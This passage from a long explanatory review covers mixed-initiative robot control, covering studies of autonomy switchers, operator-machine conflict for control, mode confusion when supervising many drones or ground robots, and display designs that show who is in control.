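They concluded that it was too sensitive to drops in performance. This may be because the error in the formula measures how slow the robot is but not why. An operator who stops to look at something or reverses away from a wall produces the same reading as one who has stopped driving to do something else. The recordings may also have been a poor guide, because people had sometimes changed level out of preference or because they expected trouble, not because the robot was already slow.

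The next version used fuzzy logic, which lets a reading belong partly to several categories. An E of 0.07, for example, is two-thirds "medium" and one-quarter "large". The switcher follows whichever of these rules fits best:

- If the error is small or medium, keep the current level.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change the level.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, keep the current level.

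The fuzzy categories made little difference to the timing. "Large" overtakes "medium" at about 0.074, so a stationary robot would trigger a switch at the 22nd sample instead of the 20th. The rule about reversing is a bigger change, because an operator backing out of a corner now keeps control however large the error becomes. This version also restarts its average after every switch and waits a couple of seconds before it can switch again.

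### Faster in simulation but not in a real building

Chiou and colleagues tested the fuzzy version twice, comparing it with a system in which only the operator could change the level.

| Average per run | Simulation (16 people) | Real robot (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, operator-only switching | 419 seconds | 328 seconds |
| Time, mixed initiative | 374 seconds | 350 seconds |
| Level changes, operator-only switching | 10.4 | 9.1 |
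| Level changes, mixed initiative | 13.6 | 15.1 |
| Of these, started by the switcher | 1.3 | 3.4 |

In the simulation, participants drove a robot through an arena and back. Artificial sensor noise hindered the autonomous driving in one area, and in another the participants had to judge whether pairs of rotated shapes were identical. Mixed initiative was significantly faster than operator-only switching, and participants rated it as less work.

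The operator-only times came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice could explain some or all of the gain. In another condition, where only the switcher could change the level, the average time was 392 seconds. Practice at timing the switches cannot explain that result, but familiarity with the arena and the shape task still could.

The switcher also did little in the mixed-initiative runs, and for four of the 16 people it never changed the level. Its presence may have helped operators concentrate on the shapes. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

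The second experiment took place in a university building. Participants searched three areas for hazard signs and stuffed animals representing victims, then sketched their findings on a floor plan. A box missing from the map narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces disturbed the robot's laser sensor. The researchers varied the order of the conditions, which removed the main weakness of the simulation.

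This time mixed initiative had no clear advantage. It averaged 22 seconds slower than operator-only switching, but the difference was not statistically significant, and an experiment with 12 people could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Operator-only switching was significantly faster than pure teleoperation, which took 366 seconds, but mixed initiative was not. The number of level changes rose significantly, from 9.1 to 15.1.

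### Conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result mainly to conflict for control, in which the operator and the machine repeatedly reverse each other's changes of authority. Some participants drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, although they had set the robot's goal at the center of the room. The switcher detected a lack of progress toward the goal and changed to autonomy. The operator, who had not finished reading, changed back. The robot was still off its planned path, so the error could build up and trigger another switch.

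In Dehais, Causse and Tremblay's low-battery experiment, there was a good reason for the robot to leave while the operator was still reading. In the present case, however, the operator had the better information, because the switcher was using a goal that the operator had dropped.

The counts fit this explanation. Mixed initiative added 6.0 level changes per run, 3.4 by the switcher and 2.6 by the operators. If operators had reversed every change the switcher made and otherwise behaved as before, the increase would have been 6.8. But these averages do not show which changes were reversals. Participants' comments are more direct evidence. Many said the switcher sometimes made sensible changes, but they also found it intrusive at times and felt unable to drive freely.

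Conflict may not explain the slow runs, however. Runs in which the switcher made more changes tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.68. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean conflicts wasted time or struggling operators triggered more switches. The second explanation is possible because the switcher is designed to act when progress is slow.

Every participant also drove with operator-only switching, so the researchers could check whether the people who triggered the most switches were also slow in those runs. If they were, difficulty with the task would be the more likely cause of their slowness. As it stands, the experiment gives good evidence that conflicts happened, but not of how much time they added.

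Conflict for control can also cause mode confusion. In the simulation, an alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen notice announced each change and the new level, but not the reason for the change. Even an operator who hears every announcement may fall behind when control changes quickly. If a single button toggles between the two levels, an operator might press it to take over a struggling robot just after the switcher has handed over control, which would return control to the robot. Separate buttons for teleoperation and autonomy would avoid this error, because pressing the button for the current level would change nothing.

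Operators may get better at working with such a switcher. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had ten people each complete five simulated runs with mixed initiative. After each run, participants rated how well they and the robot had understood each other's intentions. The average rating rose from 4.15 to 4.8 out of 5, and people who gave higher ratings changed the autonomy level less often and finished sooner. Still, such ratings can miss hidden gaps in understanding like those of Sarter and Woods's pilots.

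### Sensing attention, intentions and terrain

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce these conflicts, but not all of them have been tried on people.

| Remedy | People tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sense whether the operator is facing the screen | 8, in simulation | No significant difference |
| Sense attention and infer what the operator intends | 13, in simulation | Conflicts fell from 9.9 to 4.8 |
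| Predict the best level for the terrain ahead | 14, in simulation | Significantly fewer conflicts |
| Negotiate, using a logic-based module (2024) | None | Proposal only |
| Put a price on each switch (2026) | None | Lowest cost with a simulated operator |

The original switcher could hand a struggling robot to someone who was busy with another task. Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, addressed this by using a webcam to estimate which way the operator's head was turned. If the operator was not facing the control screen, the robot stayed in autonomy or switched to it.

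With this rule, the average number of level changes fell from 6.4 to 5.5, and participants reported slightly less workload. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the runs took about the same time. Some participants had been frustrated when the original switcher interrupted their other task to give them control. The new rule prevented these interruptions.

The low-battery experiment showed that someone can face the screen without paying attention to the right part of it. The rule would not have helped with the hazard signs either, because an operator reading a sign through the robot's camera is facing the screen.

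In that case, the switcher has to infer what the operator is trying to do. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a switcher that uses both the operator's attention and an estimate of their intentions. It cut the average number of conflicts by about half compared with the original switcher. Collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23 and level changes from 28 to 16, but completion time did not differ significantly. These results are encouraging evidence that a switcher with better information about the operator interferes less, but the study tested the two additions together, and nearly five conflicts per run remained.

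Another approach bases the decision on the terrain. In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) divided the robot's route into areas with sensor noise, uneven ground, both or neither. They used earlier simulations to calculate how well the robot coped with each kind of area at each level of autonomy. The software then chose the better level whenever the robot entered a new area. An operator who paused to read a sign would not trigger a switch, because the decision does not depend on current progress. However, the researchers had labeled the areas in advance, which would be hard to do in a collapsed building.

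Ramesh and colleagues found fewer conflicts than with the original switcher. They asked participants to say "Conflict" when they had to override the software, and separately counted overrides within two seconds of a switch. The two-second limit catches operators who notice a change and disagree at once, but it could miss confused operators, since even the people who understood the low-battery conflict took longer than two seconds to resolve it.

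All three designs give the switcher better information about the operator or the terrain, but the operator does not learn from these additions why a switch has happened.

### Negotiating a change

Chiou and colleagues also suggested letting the operator and the switcher negotiate before control changes. For instance, the operator could refuse to hand over control mid-maneuver, and the switcher could insist in a critical situation.

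In 2022, researchers tested a negotiating switcher with human operators. It avoided conflicts over control and led to fewer collisions than the original switcher, and operators found it less intrusive.

*Negotiating Control* (Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou, 2024) proposes a more elaborate system. A fast component, trained by trial and error, drives the robot. A slower one uses formal logic to check whether the robot's behavior follows explicit rules, including social and ethical ones. Both feed into a negotiation module, which resolves disagreements and sets the level of autonomy. The system would also learn from times when the operator took over.

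Explicit rules could help operators see the machine's reasons, because a display could name the rule behind a request for control. Bakirtzis and colleagues do not specify such a display, report no experiment, and do not say how long a negotiation may last. A drone heading for a tree, for example, needs a default action in case the operator does not reply in time.

### Putting a price on each switch

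*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026) presents a theory in which every change of authority takes effort. The software can take over from the operator only if the operator agrees, but the operator can take over from the software either by agreement or by overriding it.

The calculation uses four quantities:

- *D* is the future cost that would be saved by having the operator in control instead of the software.
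- *h* is the operator's cost of switching, such as the effort of shifting attention.
- *a* is the software's cost of switching.
- *p* is the operator's tendency to override, expressed as the probability that an override takes place when the theory calls for one.

Banik and Hovakimyan set *h* to 0.3 and *a* to 0.2 in their simulation. Suppose the software is in control and *D* is 0.6. The best choice then depends on the operator:

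| Choice | Net saving | If *p* = 0.7 | If *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the software in control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rely on an override | *pD* − *h* | **0.12** | −0.06 |
| Agree on a handover | *D* − *h* − *a* | 0.10 | **0.10** |

Relying on an override is best when the operator readily overrides, but an agreed handover is better when the operator is more reluctant. An override can be the best choice only if *p*, the operator's tendency to override, is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 here. If *p* is lower, Banik and Hovakimyan recommend alerting the operator or making it easier to switch. The software can estimate *p* from how often the operator has overridden it.

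Anyone using the theory should compare the costs directly, because the printed conditions for a handover do not quite match them. At a *p* of 0.4, those conditions are met once *D* exceeds about 0.33. But a handover has a cost of 0.5, so leaving the software in control would have a lower cost until *D* reaches 0.5.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone descending to a target height. Its total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated operator always had control and 45.6 when the software did. A simple rule that switched whenever the error crossed a threshold had a total cost of 55.3, worse than never switching. This result fits the failure of Chiou and colleagues' first version and is another reason not to switch on error alone.

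The simulation is weak evidence about real operators. The descent lasted three seconds, and control changed hands an average of 1.8 times. A person could hardly follow those changes, let alone fly well between them. The simulated operator's tendency to override also followed a schedule the researchers had written in advance.

A more basic problem is that the theory assumes the operator and the switcher share a goal. The conflicts over hazard signs arose because the operator's goal had changed and the switcher's had not. A more accurate penalty for each switch would not have corrected the switcher's goal.

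Requiring the operator's consent would have prevented those conflicts, since the software could not have taken over while the operator was still reading. But it would also stop the software from rescuing a robot whose operator is too busy to respond, which was one of the main reasons for building the switcher. The system would also no longer be mixed-initiative by Jiang and Arkin's definition, because only the operator could seize control.

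The estimate of *p* is also ambiguous. An operator may rarely override the software because they trust it, or because they have not noticed that it is in control. Both cases produce the same low value, but only the second is mode confusion. An alert that names who is in control would help an operator who had not noticed, but would only interrupt one who already trusts the software.

### Giving the reason for a switch

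None of the experiments described above isolated the effect of telling operators why the switcher had acted. Chiou and colleagues suggested that doing so could make handovers smoother. At the hazard sign, a message such as "No progress toward room center" would have shown the operator that the switcher was using an old goal. The operator could then have set a new goal near the sign instead of repeatedly taking control back.

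The closest recent evidence comes from systems that blend the operator's and robot's commands. In one scenario in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), assistance that did not convey the robot's intent led to more disagreement than no assistance, while assistance that did convey it reduced disagreement. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) found that feedback about the robot's inferred goal improved coordination, but revealing everything the robot had inferred did not consistently help further. A short reason may therefore be enough, although an operator who has just lost control entirely might need a fuller explanation than someone whose commands the software is only adjusting.

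The question now extends to software assistants that send messages or change appointments for their users. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) still lists the decision about when to act, ask or transfer control among the field's open challenges. For mobile robots, a useful next experiment would keep the switcher the same and vary only the announcement, telling one group the new autonomy level and another both the level and the reason for the change. Researchers could then count reversals over a period longer than two seconds and ask operators during the run who is in control and what goal the robot is pursuing.

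## Keeping track of modes across many different vehicles

In the experiments on conflict for control, each operator had only one robot to watch. An operator who supervises a dozen vehicles may be looking at one when another changes mode, and may not check the one that changed for some time.

Twelve vehicles with 6 modes each can be in 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations of modes. If the vehicles work independently, the operator only has to remember 12 separate modes, and an analyst can check one vehicle at a time whether its actual mode matches the one the operator believes it is in. The combinations become important when vehicles depend on each other, as when a drone that relays another's radio signal flies home on a low battery.

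Time is the tighter limit. If the operator looks at each of 12 vehicles for five seconds in turn, a full round takes 60 seconds. The operator then sees an unannounced mode change 30 seconds after it happens, on average, and a drone flying at 10 meters per second covers 300 meters in that time.

The problem of unseen mode changes grows faster than the number of vehicles. Suppose each vehicle changes mode by itself at random, about once every ten minutes, and the operator checks the vehicles in turn. With 4 vehicles, a round of checks takes 20 seconds, and at least one vehicle is in a mode the operator has not yet seen about 6 percent of the time. With 12 vehicles, this rises to about 45 percent, because there are three times as many changes and each goes unseen for three times as long. These figures apply only if the operator does nothing but check vehicles. If the operator spends two minutes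 helping one vehicle, nobody checks the other 11 during that time.

### Errors that need more than one vehicle

Some kinds of confusion arise only with several vehicles, or become much more likely. For example, an operator may read "Hold" on one drone's annunciator, attribute it to a neighboring drone that is moving, and treat that drone as if it were hovering. A clearer link between each annunciator and its vehicle might prevent this error, but a clearer mode name would not, because the operator read the mode correctly.

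Operators can also be misled by a label that means different things on different machines. Moving the sticks normally gives the pilot control of a PX4 drone in Return, but it had no effect on the T150 in Return to Launch. A label's meaning can also vary within a single control system. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robot teams in which a four-legged robot does a "rock measurement" job with a spectrometer or a microscope, while a wheeled robot grinds away the rock's surface first. The robots normally choose their own jobs, so an operator who loses track of which robot took this one could lose the surface they wanted to study. A single aircraft could cause similar confusion if it changed from one company's autonomy software to another's in flight, because it would look the same but might respond differently.

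Group commands can also leave a fleet in different modes, because an autopilot may reject a mode whose requirements the vehicle does not meet. If the operator orders 12 drones to start their missions and two have no satellite positioning, ten will leave and two will stay in their old mode. Those two are easy to miss when the operator sees most of the group moving off.

Finally, vehicles can change mode together after a shared fault, as the US Navy's idled drone boats apparently did. The operator will probably notice something has happened, but looking at 12 vehicles for five seconds each takes a minute. The 45 percent figure does not cover this case, because it is based on vehicles changing mode independently.

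Each error has a different remedy, but the main experiments with several vehicles did not count them separately, so it is unclear which is most common.

### Calling plays in a robot game

Operators can cope with many vehicles by delegating. In an interface called Playbook, the operator picks a "play", a named behavior that one or more robots carry out by themselves. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested this approach in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag (*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, 2005). Each participant used plays, waypoints or both to command up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents.

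In the first of three experiments, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could mix plays with waypoints, although their workload rose slightly. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands were and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight robots.

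Flexibility may have stopped helping because choosing between several ways to give a command takes effort. Flexible control may also have left some robots following plays and others waypoints, giving participants more to remember. The results cannot separate these explanations because they cover performance and workload but not what participants knew about each robot.

Switching between robots or tasks also slows operators down. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), describes an experiment by Squire and colleagues that also used RoboFlag. Participants took several seconds longer to respond after switching tasks, especially when automation was involved, and also after switching between attack and defense. Even so, missions were shorter with an interface that let them choose between automated sequences and waypoints.

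In a later capture-the-flag experiment, people took longer to switch between tasks when the robots were highly automated. Switches were no slower with eight robots than with four, but a larger team may require more of them. If each switch in the 12-vehicle round took three extra seconds, the round would take 96 seconds and the average wait would rise to 48 seconds. The measured delays were for choosing and giving commands, so switching only to look at another vehicle may add less time.

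### When one vehicle's alert hides another change

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested whether people notice changes while supervising a drone and a ground robot. Sixteen participants completed simulated five-minute missions. They identified targets that the drone had found, answered radio messages, and restarted or rerouted the ground robot whenever it stopped and its status bar flashed. They also had to press the space bar whenever a target's icon moved on the map.

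Participants noticed 13.3 percent of the icon changes during a flash, compared with 35.2 percent of those that happened while they were working on the drone's targets. When the number of targets doubled from 10 to 20, the share of changes they noticed while working on targets fell from 42.2 to 28.1 percent.

The icons showed the positions of targets, not the modes of vehicles, so this is indirect evidence about mode awareness, but it is still worrying for anyone who relies on alerts. Participants usually missed a change elsewhere that coincided with the ground robot's request for help. The flash may not have been the only cause, because it also prompted participants to switch to the robot's camera view. Either way, a more prominent alert for one vehicle could make a change in another harder to notice.

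In a second experiment, another 16 people could get help from software that identified the drone's targets. The software stayed off in some missions and came on halfway through in others. In a third set, it came on halfway through only if the participant had noticed too few of the first four icon changes. This is adaptive automation, in which the system adjusts its help to the operator or the situation. Participants noticed more changes and reported less workload with the software, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that the adaptive version helped most.

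That last finding is hard to explain, because in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions participants got the same help at about the same time as they did under the fixed schedule. The rule switched the software on in every high-workload adaptive mission and in all but four of the 32 low-workload ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the software has to choose when to take over a task, though it is good evidence that taking over one task frees attention for others.

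### Who should change the level of autonomy

When software changes the level of autonomy, the operator has less work than if they made every change themselves, but may not be able to predict the changes. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe this trade-off in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. They recommend that adaptive systems, at least initially, either ask permission or warn the operator that a change will happen unless the operator overrides it. They make an exception for safety responses, which could start without permission.

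Having a vehicle ask permission or give a warning before it changes mode is sensible with one vehicle, but harder with many. If 12 vehicles each ask for permission once every ten minutes, the operator gets more than one request a minute. Warnings take less work, but an operator who is busy driving one robot may not read a warning about another before its mode changes, in which case the warning has no more effect than if it had never been sent.

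Drone simulations that Chen and colleagues reviewed do not settle whether automation should wait for the operator's consent or act unless the operator objects. Ruff and colleagues (2002) gave participants one, two or four drones. Participants were most aware of the situation when the automation needed their consent, but their awareness fell under both approaches as the number of drones rose. Cummings and Mitchell (2006) tested four drones. When plans had to change often, participants did worst with the level of automation closest to requiring consent. When the automation acted unless they objected, they understood the current situation better than at lower levels of automation but destroyed more targets by mistake.

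### A better score with less attention for each vehicle

Researchers have often asked how many vehicles one person can control. The experiments that Chen and colleagues reviewed give answers that depend heavily on the task:

| Task | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites with ground robots (Trouvain and Wolf, 2002) | 2, 4 or 8 | More inspections with 4 than with 2, but no further gain with 8 |
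| Searching for victims with ground robots (Wang and colleagues, 2009) | 4, 8 or 12 | Most victims found with 8, while workload kept rising |
| Selecting targets seen by drones (Galster and colleagues, 2006) | 4, 6 or 8 | Main task only slightly worse with more drones, but a monitoring task clearly worse with 8 |

These scores can improve while the operator pays less attention to each vehicle. When Trouvain and Wolf's participants went from two robots to four, they completed more inspections, but each robot waited more than twice as long for the operator after reaching a site. A robot that changed mode by itself could presumably also have gone unnoticed for longer, and the number of inspections would not have shown that delay.

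Chadwick (2006) studied a problem closer to mode confusion. Participants controlled one, two or four ground robots, and sometimes a robot was working properly but doing the wrong thing for the situation, such as following a poor route. The robot could not detect this, so the operator had to notice it without an alert. Limits on attention affected this task the most.

Operators of a mixed fleet may also divide their attention unevenly. In a 2008 experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants who had both a drone and ground robots tended to rely on the drone and ignore a ground robot that would have been just as useful. An operator who does this will take much longer than 30 seconds to notice a mode change in the neglected vehicle.

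### One commander, a hundred robots

Field trials have far exceeded these numbers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the OFFSET program to develop swarms of air and ground robots for small infantry units. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last of the program's six field experiments, at an urban combat training site at Fort Campbell.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), written by researchers who took part, answers with a clear yes. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from five components, partly using body sensors. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions. According to Oregon State University, each overload lasted only a few minutes.

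The commander could manage so many robots because they did not supervise each one individually. Oregon State University explains that commanders selected a play and made small adjustments to it, much as participants did in RoboFlag. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* describes an OFFSET swarm of 130 robots. Shane Clark of Raytheon BBN said its operator dealt with the swarm "as a collective, not as individuals".

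An operator who looked at each of 100 robots for five seconds would need more than eight minutes to check them all, so on average a mode change would go unseen for over four minutes. The trial is strong evidence that one trained person can direct a swarm through a mission, but it doesn't show that the person knew what each robot was doing. With plays of this kind, they may not have needed to know.

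### Robots out of radio range

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots with very poor communication explored unknown caves and reported the objects they found. The largest team had up to 12 robots, according to Oberacker and colleagues, and often combined walking, wheeled and flying machines.

Several teams let the robots decide where to explore next. On some of these teams, the robots also bid for tasks according to their abilities, so the operator didn't have to assign each one. But the operator then has to check the display to find out which robot has taken a task. If that robot is out of radio range, the display can show only the last mode it reported, however often the operator checks.

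### Three levels of control in MOSAIC

MOSAIC lets the operator change the level of autonomy of one robot or the whole team. Oberacker and colleagues define three levels:

- At mission level, the robots choose jobs from a shared map and tell each other their plans. If the operator changes the jobs or their priorities, this affects the whole team.
- At task level, a single robot carries out a job by itself. The operator can send it to a particular place or disable some of its actions.
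- At driver level, the operator moves the robot directly, although software may still stop it from walking into an obstacle.

These names are easy to learn, but returning a robot to mission level could still cause a surprise. In the published control loop, a robot released from direct control picks the available job that scores best at that moment. The score depends partly on distance, so a robot that an operator has driven across the site may not return to its previous job.

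The researchers tested MOSAIC in a Swiss quarry in February, in a 40-minute mission modeled on prospecting for resources on the Moon. They describe a team of five robots, but water damage kept one out of the final mission, so the results come from four. The robots completed 14 of 17 measurements. The operator was busy for 78.2 percent of the mission: 31.4 percent driving robots directly, 27.3 percent monitoring and 19.5 percent troubleshooting.

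The robots needed very different amounts of help. The operator drove Spot for 17 percent of the mission because of a software and network fault, but drove Dilly for only 0.1 percent. Direct driving requires precise movements, and the operator also had to stay aware of the other three robots. Oberacker and colleagues recommend adding a second person just for driving. They now aim to run about ten robots with two or three operators, far fewer robots per person than in OFFSET.

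The software also recorded one robot's state incorrectly. It logged the wheeled robot, Husky, as planning for 80.8 percent of the mission and idle for another 8.9 percent, although Husky was taking measurements during some of that time. Oberacker and colleagues suspect that the software never confirmed Husky's claim to its jobs. The operator's station showed the live state of each robot's decision software. If it showed the same error, an operator who read it correctly could still have been wrong about what Husky was doing. The researchers measured how busy the operator was, but not whether the wrong label misled the operator.

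### What the studies measured

None of these multi-vehicle studies gives a direct score for mode awareness:

| Study | Machines per operator | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFlag, Parasuraman and colleagues | Up to 8 | Mission success, completion time and workload |
| Drone and ground robot, Parasuraman and colleagues | 2 | Map changes noticed, answers about the situation, task performance and workload |
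| Victim search, Wang and colleagues | 4 to 12 | Victims found and workload |
| OFFSET's final exercise | About 100 | Missions completed and workload |
| MOSAIC's final mission | 4 | Time the operator was busy, robot autonomy, tasks completed and mapping |

The study with a drone and a ground robot came closest to testing whether operators kept track of modes. Some of its radio questions were about the vehicles, such as whether the ground robot had needed a new route. But that question was about what had happened, not who was in control or what the robot would do next. When discussing missed mode changes, Chen and colleagues cite the simulator study in which airline pilots almost never pointed out a wrong mode.

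Newer systems have not closed this gap. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to plan how two robot arms should take apart an electric car's battery. The operator can change the plan or take control at any time, and so needs to know what each arm is about to do. The user test measured completion time and workload.

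An operator with poor mode awareness can still get a good mission score, because capable robots can finish a job without the operator following every step. The poor awareness would show when the operator had to intervene, which may happen rarely in a trial. Low workload is also an unreliable sign of mode awareness, because an operator who has not noticed that three drones are returning has less to do than one who has.

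### Common names, fewer modes and groups

Using the same mode names on every vehicle would save operators from translating between manufacturers' terms, but it helps only if the vehicles also behave alike. Otherwise a shared name hides the difference, as "rock measurement" does. A fleet owner could test each name by asking whether the vehicle obeys the stick in that mode, what it does if the link drops and what makes it leave the mode. If the answers differ between two vehicles, the modes should probably have different names. Oberacker and colleagues would prefer nearly identical software on all their robots, with differences only at driver level. They want this for stability and to reduce integration work, but it would also make shared names more reliable.

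Cutting the number of modes reduces what the operator has to learn. With three modes instead of six, 12 vehicles have about 531,000 possible combinations instead of 2.2 billion, but checking all 12 still takes a minute. Merging two modes under one name doesn't eliminate a mode if the vehicle still responds differently in each, because the difference becomes a hidden mode.

Supervising vehicles in groups saves time. If the operator can check 12 vehicles as three groups, with one five-second look at each group, a round takes 15 seconds and the average wait for a check falls to 7.5 seconds. Grouping also suits shared faults, since one message can replace a dozen. However, a group label can hide vehicles that do not fit it. For example, a group of 12 drones may be labeled "Mission" even though two of them rejected the command. The system therefore has to report exceptions as well as the group's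 mode, but a vehicle that has lost its link cannot report that it is an exception.

The exceptions matter less when another vehicle can do the same job. A commander searching a building with 100 robots may not need to know that one has stopped if others can cover its area. In the quarry, only Husky could grind a rock, so the operator had good reason to follow it individually. Operators also have good reason to follow each vehicle that could hurt someone if they are wrong about its mode, however large the group.

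## Displays that show who is in control

An operator who follows a vehicle individually needs to see more than the name of its mode. The crew at Nagoya knew that their aircraft was in go-around mode but not how to get out of it. From a vehicle's display, an operator should be able to read:

- the current mode
- who holds authority over each function, such as flight and camera
- what caused the last change
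- what could change the mode next, and when
- how to take control back

Designers can easily leave out the cause of a mode change, because it doesn't alter what the vehicle is doing now. But operators often fail to work it out. *Cockpit Automation and Mode Confusion* (Spencer, 2000), a US Air Force staff college report, describes a survey of crews who flew highly automated airliners. More than 80 percent had been surprised by the automation. Of those, 39 percent never discovered the reason and 43 percent needed someone to explain it.

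### One row for a drone on its way home

Suppose an operator is filming a flooded road with drone 4 when its battery falls to 25 percent and the drone turns for home. The operator can still aim the camera, but the autopilot now ignores the flight sticks. Selecting Position mode would give the operator control of the flight again. If the battery reaches 10 percent, the drone will land wherever it is. A status row could look like this:

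| Vehicle | Mode | In control | Reason | Next | To take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 4 (live) | Returning home | Flight: autopilot. Camera: you | Battery at 25% | Home in 4 min. Lands on the spot in 5 min | Select Position. Sticks are off |

When a drone flies itself while the operator controls the camera, a single label for the whole drone, such as "automatic" or "manual", would be wrong. The operator could also easily misjudge who is flying, because the picture still moves whenever they move the camera.

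The 5 minutes is the time the battery takes to fall from 25 to 10 percent if it loses one percentage point every 20 seconds. The flight home takes 4 minutes, which leaves 1 minute to spare. If an operator took over and hovered for 90 seconds to finish filming, the drone would come down 30 seconds short of home, or 300 meters away at 10 meters per second. If the row showed only "10% battery", the operator would have to work this out while filming.

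The row also has to distinguish confirmed modes from requested ones, since an autopilot can reject a mode command. If the link drops, "live" should change to the time since the last message, and the rest of the row should turn gray because its data is old. No layout can correct a false report from the vehicle, as when the software logged the quarry robot as planning while the robot was taking measurements.

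Twelve rows like this one would have 72 entries. The operator can't keep reading them all, so the display also has to draw attention to a row when the operator needs to read it.

### Words that describe behavior

Most displays name the mode in text, and some names are much more useful than others. On the MD-11 airliner, the annunciator shows how the automation is controlling speed and altitude, but the pilot has to work out what the aircraft is trying to achieve. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) describes two descents that look almost the same on the annunciator. It shows "PITCH" and "IDLE" in both, because the aircraft controls its speed by pitching up or down while the engines idle.

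In one case, the aircraft started its descent late and is flying faster to get back to its planned path, so it may miss an altitude limit. In the other, the planned path was too steep, and the aircraft is holding its speed until the path becomes shallower. In the example, the annunciator differs only in the target speed, which is 355 knots instead of 340.

Feary and colleagues tested an annunciator that read "LATE DESCENT" in the first case and "DESCENT OVERSPEED" in the second. Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots, in three groups, flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. The experimenters stopped the simulator eight times to ask the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what the annunciator would show next.

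| Correct answers | Existing annunciator | Existing annunciator, with training | New annunciator, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current behavior | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Next annunciation | 79% | 86% | 91% |

Experience does not explain the third group's lead, since its pilots averaged 604 hours on the MD-11 and the first group's averaged 1,672. But the test favored the new annunciator. Pilots who used it had one mode name to predict where the others had two. They could also partly copy the answer about current behavior, because the answer sheet used the same names as the new display. The design was meant to spare pilots from translating what the display showed, but they could copy a name without understanding it. On a separate quiz about the next situation, which was the same for every group, the third group scored 83 percent and the first 79 percent. The new names therefore seem to have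 helped pilots more with identifying current behavior than with predicting what came next.

Airliner displays have changed little despite such results. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) attributes this to economics, because airlines want pilots to be able to fly several models under one qualification, and a new interface adds training costs and makes certification riskier. Mumaw therefore proposes adding an extra display to existing cockpits, an "interpreter" that would show in simple graphics what the automation is doing and what it will do next. At the time of the paper, this work had reached only an initial evaluation. A drone maker that can update its ground station software probably faces fewer obstacles to changing its displays.

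Another NASA design, described in *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State*, predicts the aircraft's path for the next five minutes from the automation's current state and planned changes, and draws it for the pilots. NASA evaluated it with pilots in a simulator. A similar drawing for drone 4 could show the route home and the place where the battery would run down to 10 percent. The operator would then see at once that a 90-second delay moves the landing to the wrong side of a river.

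### Color, symbols and a record of past changes

Operators can read color quickly if they know what it represents. *Robot Health Indicator* (Ramesh, Englund and colleagues, 2023) borrows the health bar from video games to help operators decide when to change a robot's level of autonomy. The bar shows a score from 0 to 1 for how well the robot can work despite problems such as rough ground and sensor noise. It is green above 0.7 and fades through amber to red below 0.5.

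Eight people drove a simulated robot with and without the bar. They decided when to switch between manual driving and autonomous navigation while also judging pairs of rotated shapes. With the bar, they drove manually for 65 percent of the time that the robot was below 0.7, compared with 45 percent without it. Their accuracy on the shapes fell from 95 to 90 percent with the bar, and they did not finish the course any faster.

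The bar probably influenced when people took control and somewhat worsened their performance on the other task. However, each version of the display was tested in a different arena, so differences between the two arenas may have contributed. Participants also interpreted the bar differently. One took the number for seconds on a timer. Another found red and green clear but didn't know what to do about amber.

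A health bar shows the robot's condition but not who is driving it, so the bar can be red under manual control or green while a failsafe takes the robot home. If a map icon has to show both who controls the movement and whether the operator needs to act, the designer could use shape for the first and color for the second. The icon should not rely on color alone, because some operators have poor color vision.

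Highlighting can also direct attention to the readings that a mode change affects. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) reports that a green border around those readings reduced pilots' perceived workload and increased their situation awareness. The border shows pilots where something has changed, but they still have to work out why.

Operators who were busy elsewhere need a record of what they missed. If 12 vehicles each change mode once every ten minutes, an operator who spends two minutes on one of them will miss about two changes among the other 11. A short timeline beside each row could mark every change since the operator last selected that vehicle. This would be especially useful when a vehicle left a mode and came back, since its current label would not show the changes. The timeline is an idea for designers to test, and it would not help operators who never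 opened it.

### Vibration, the edge of vision and sound

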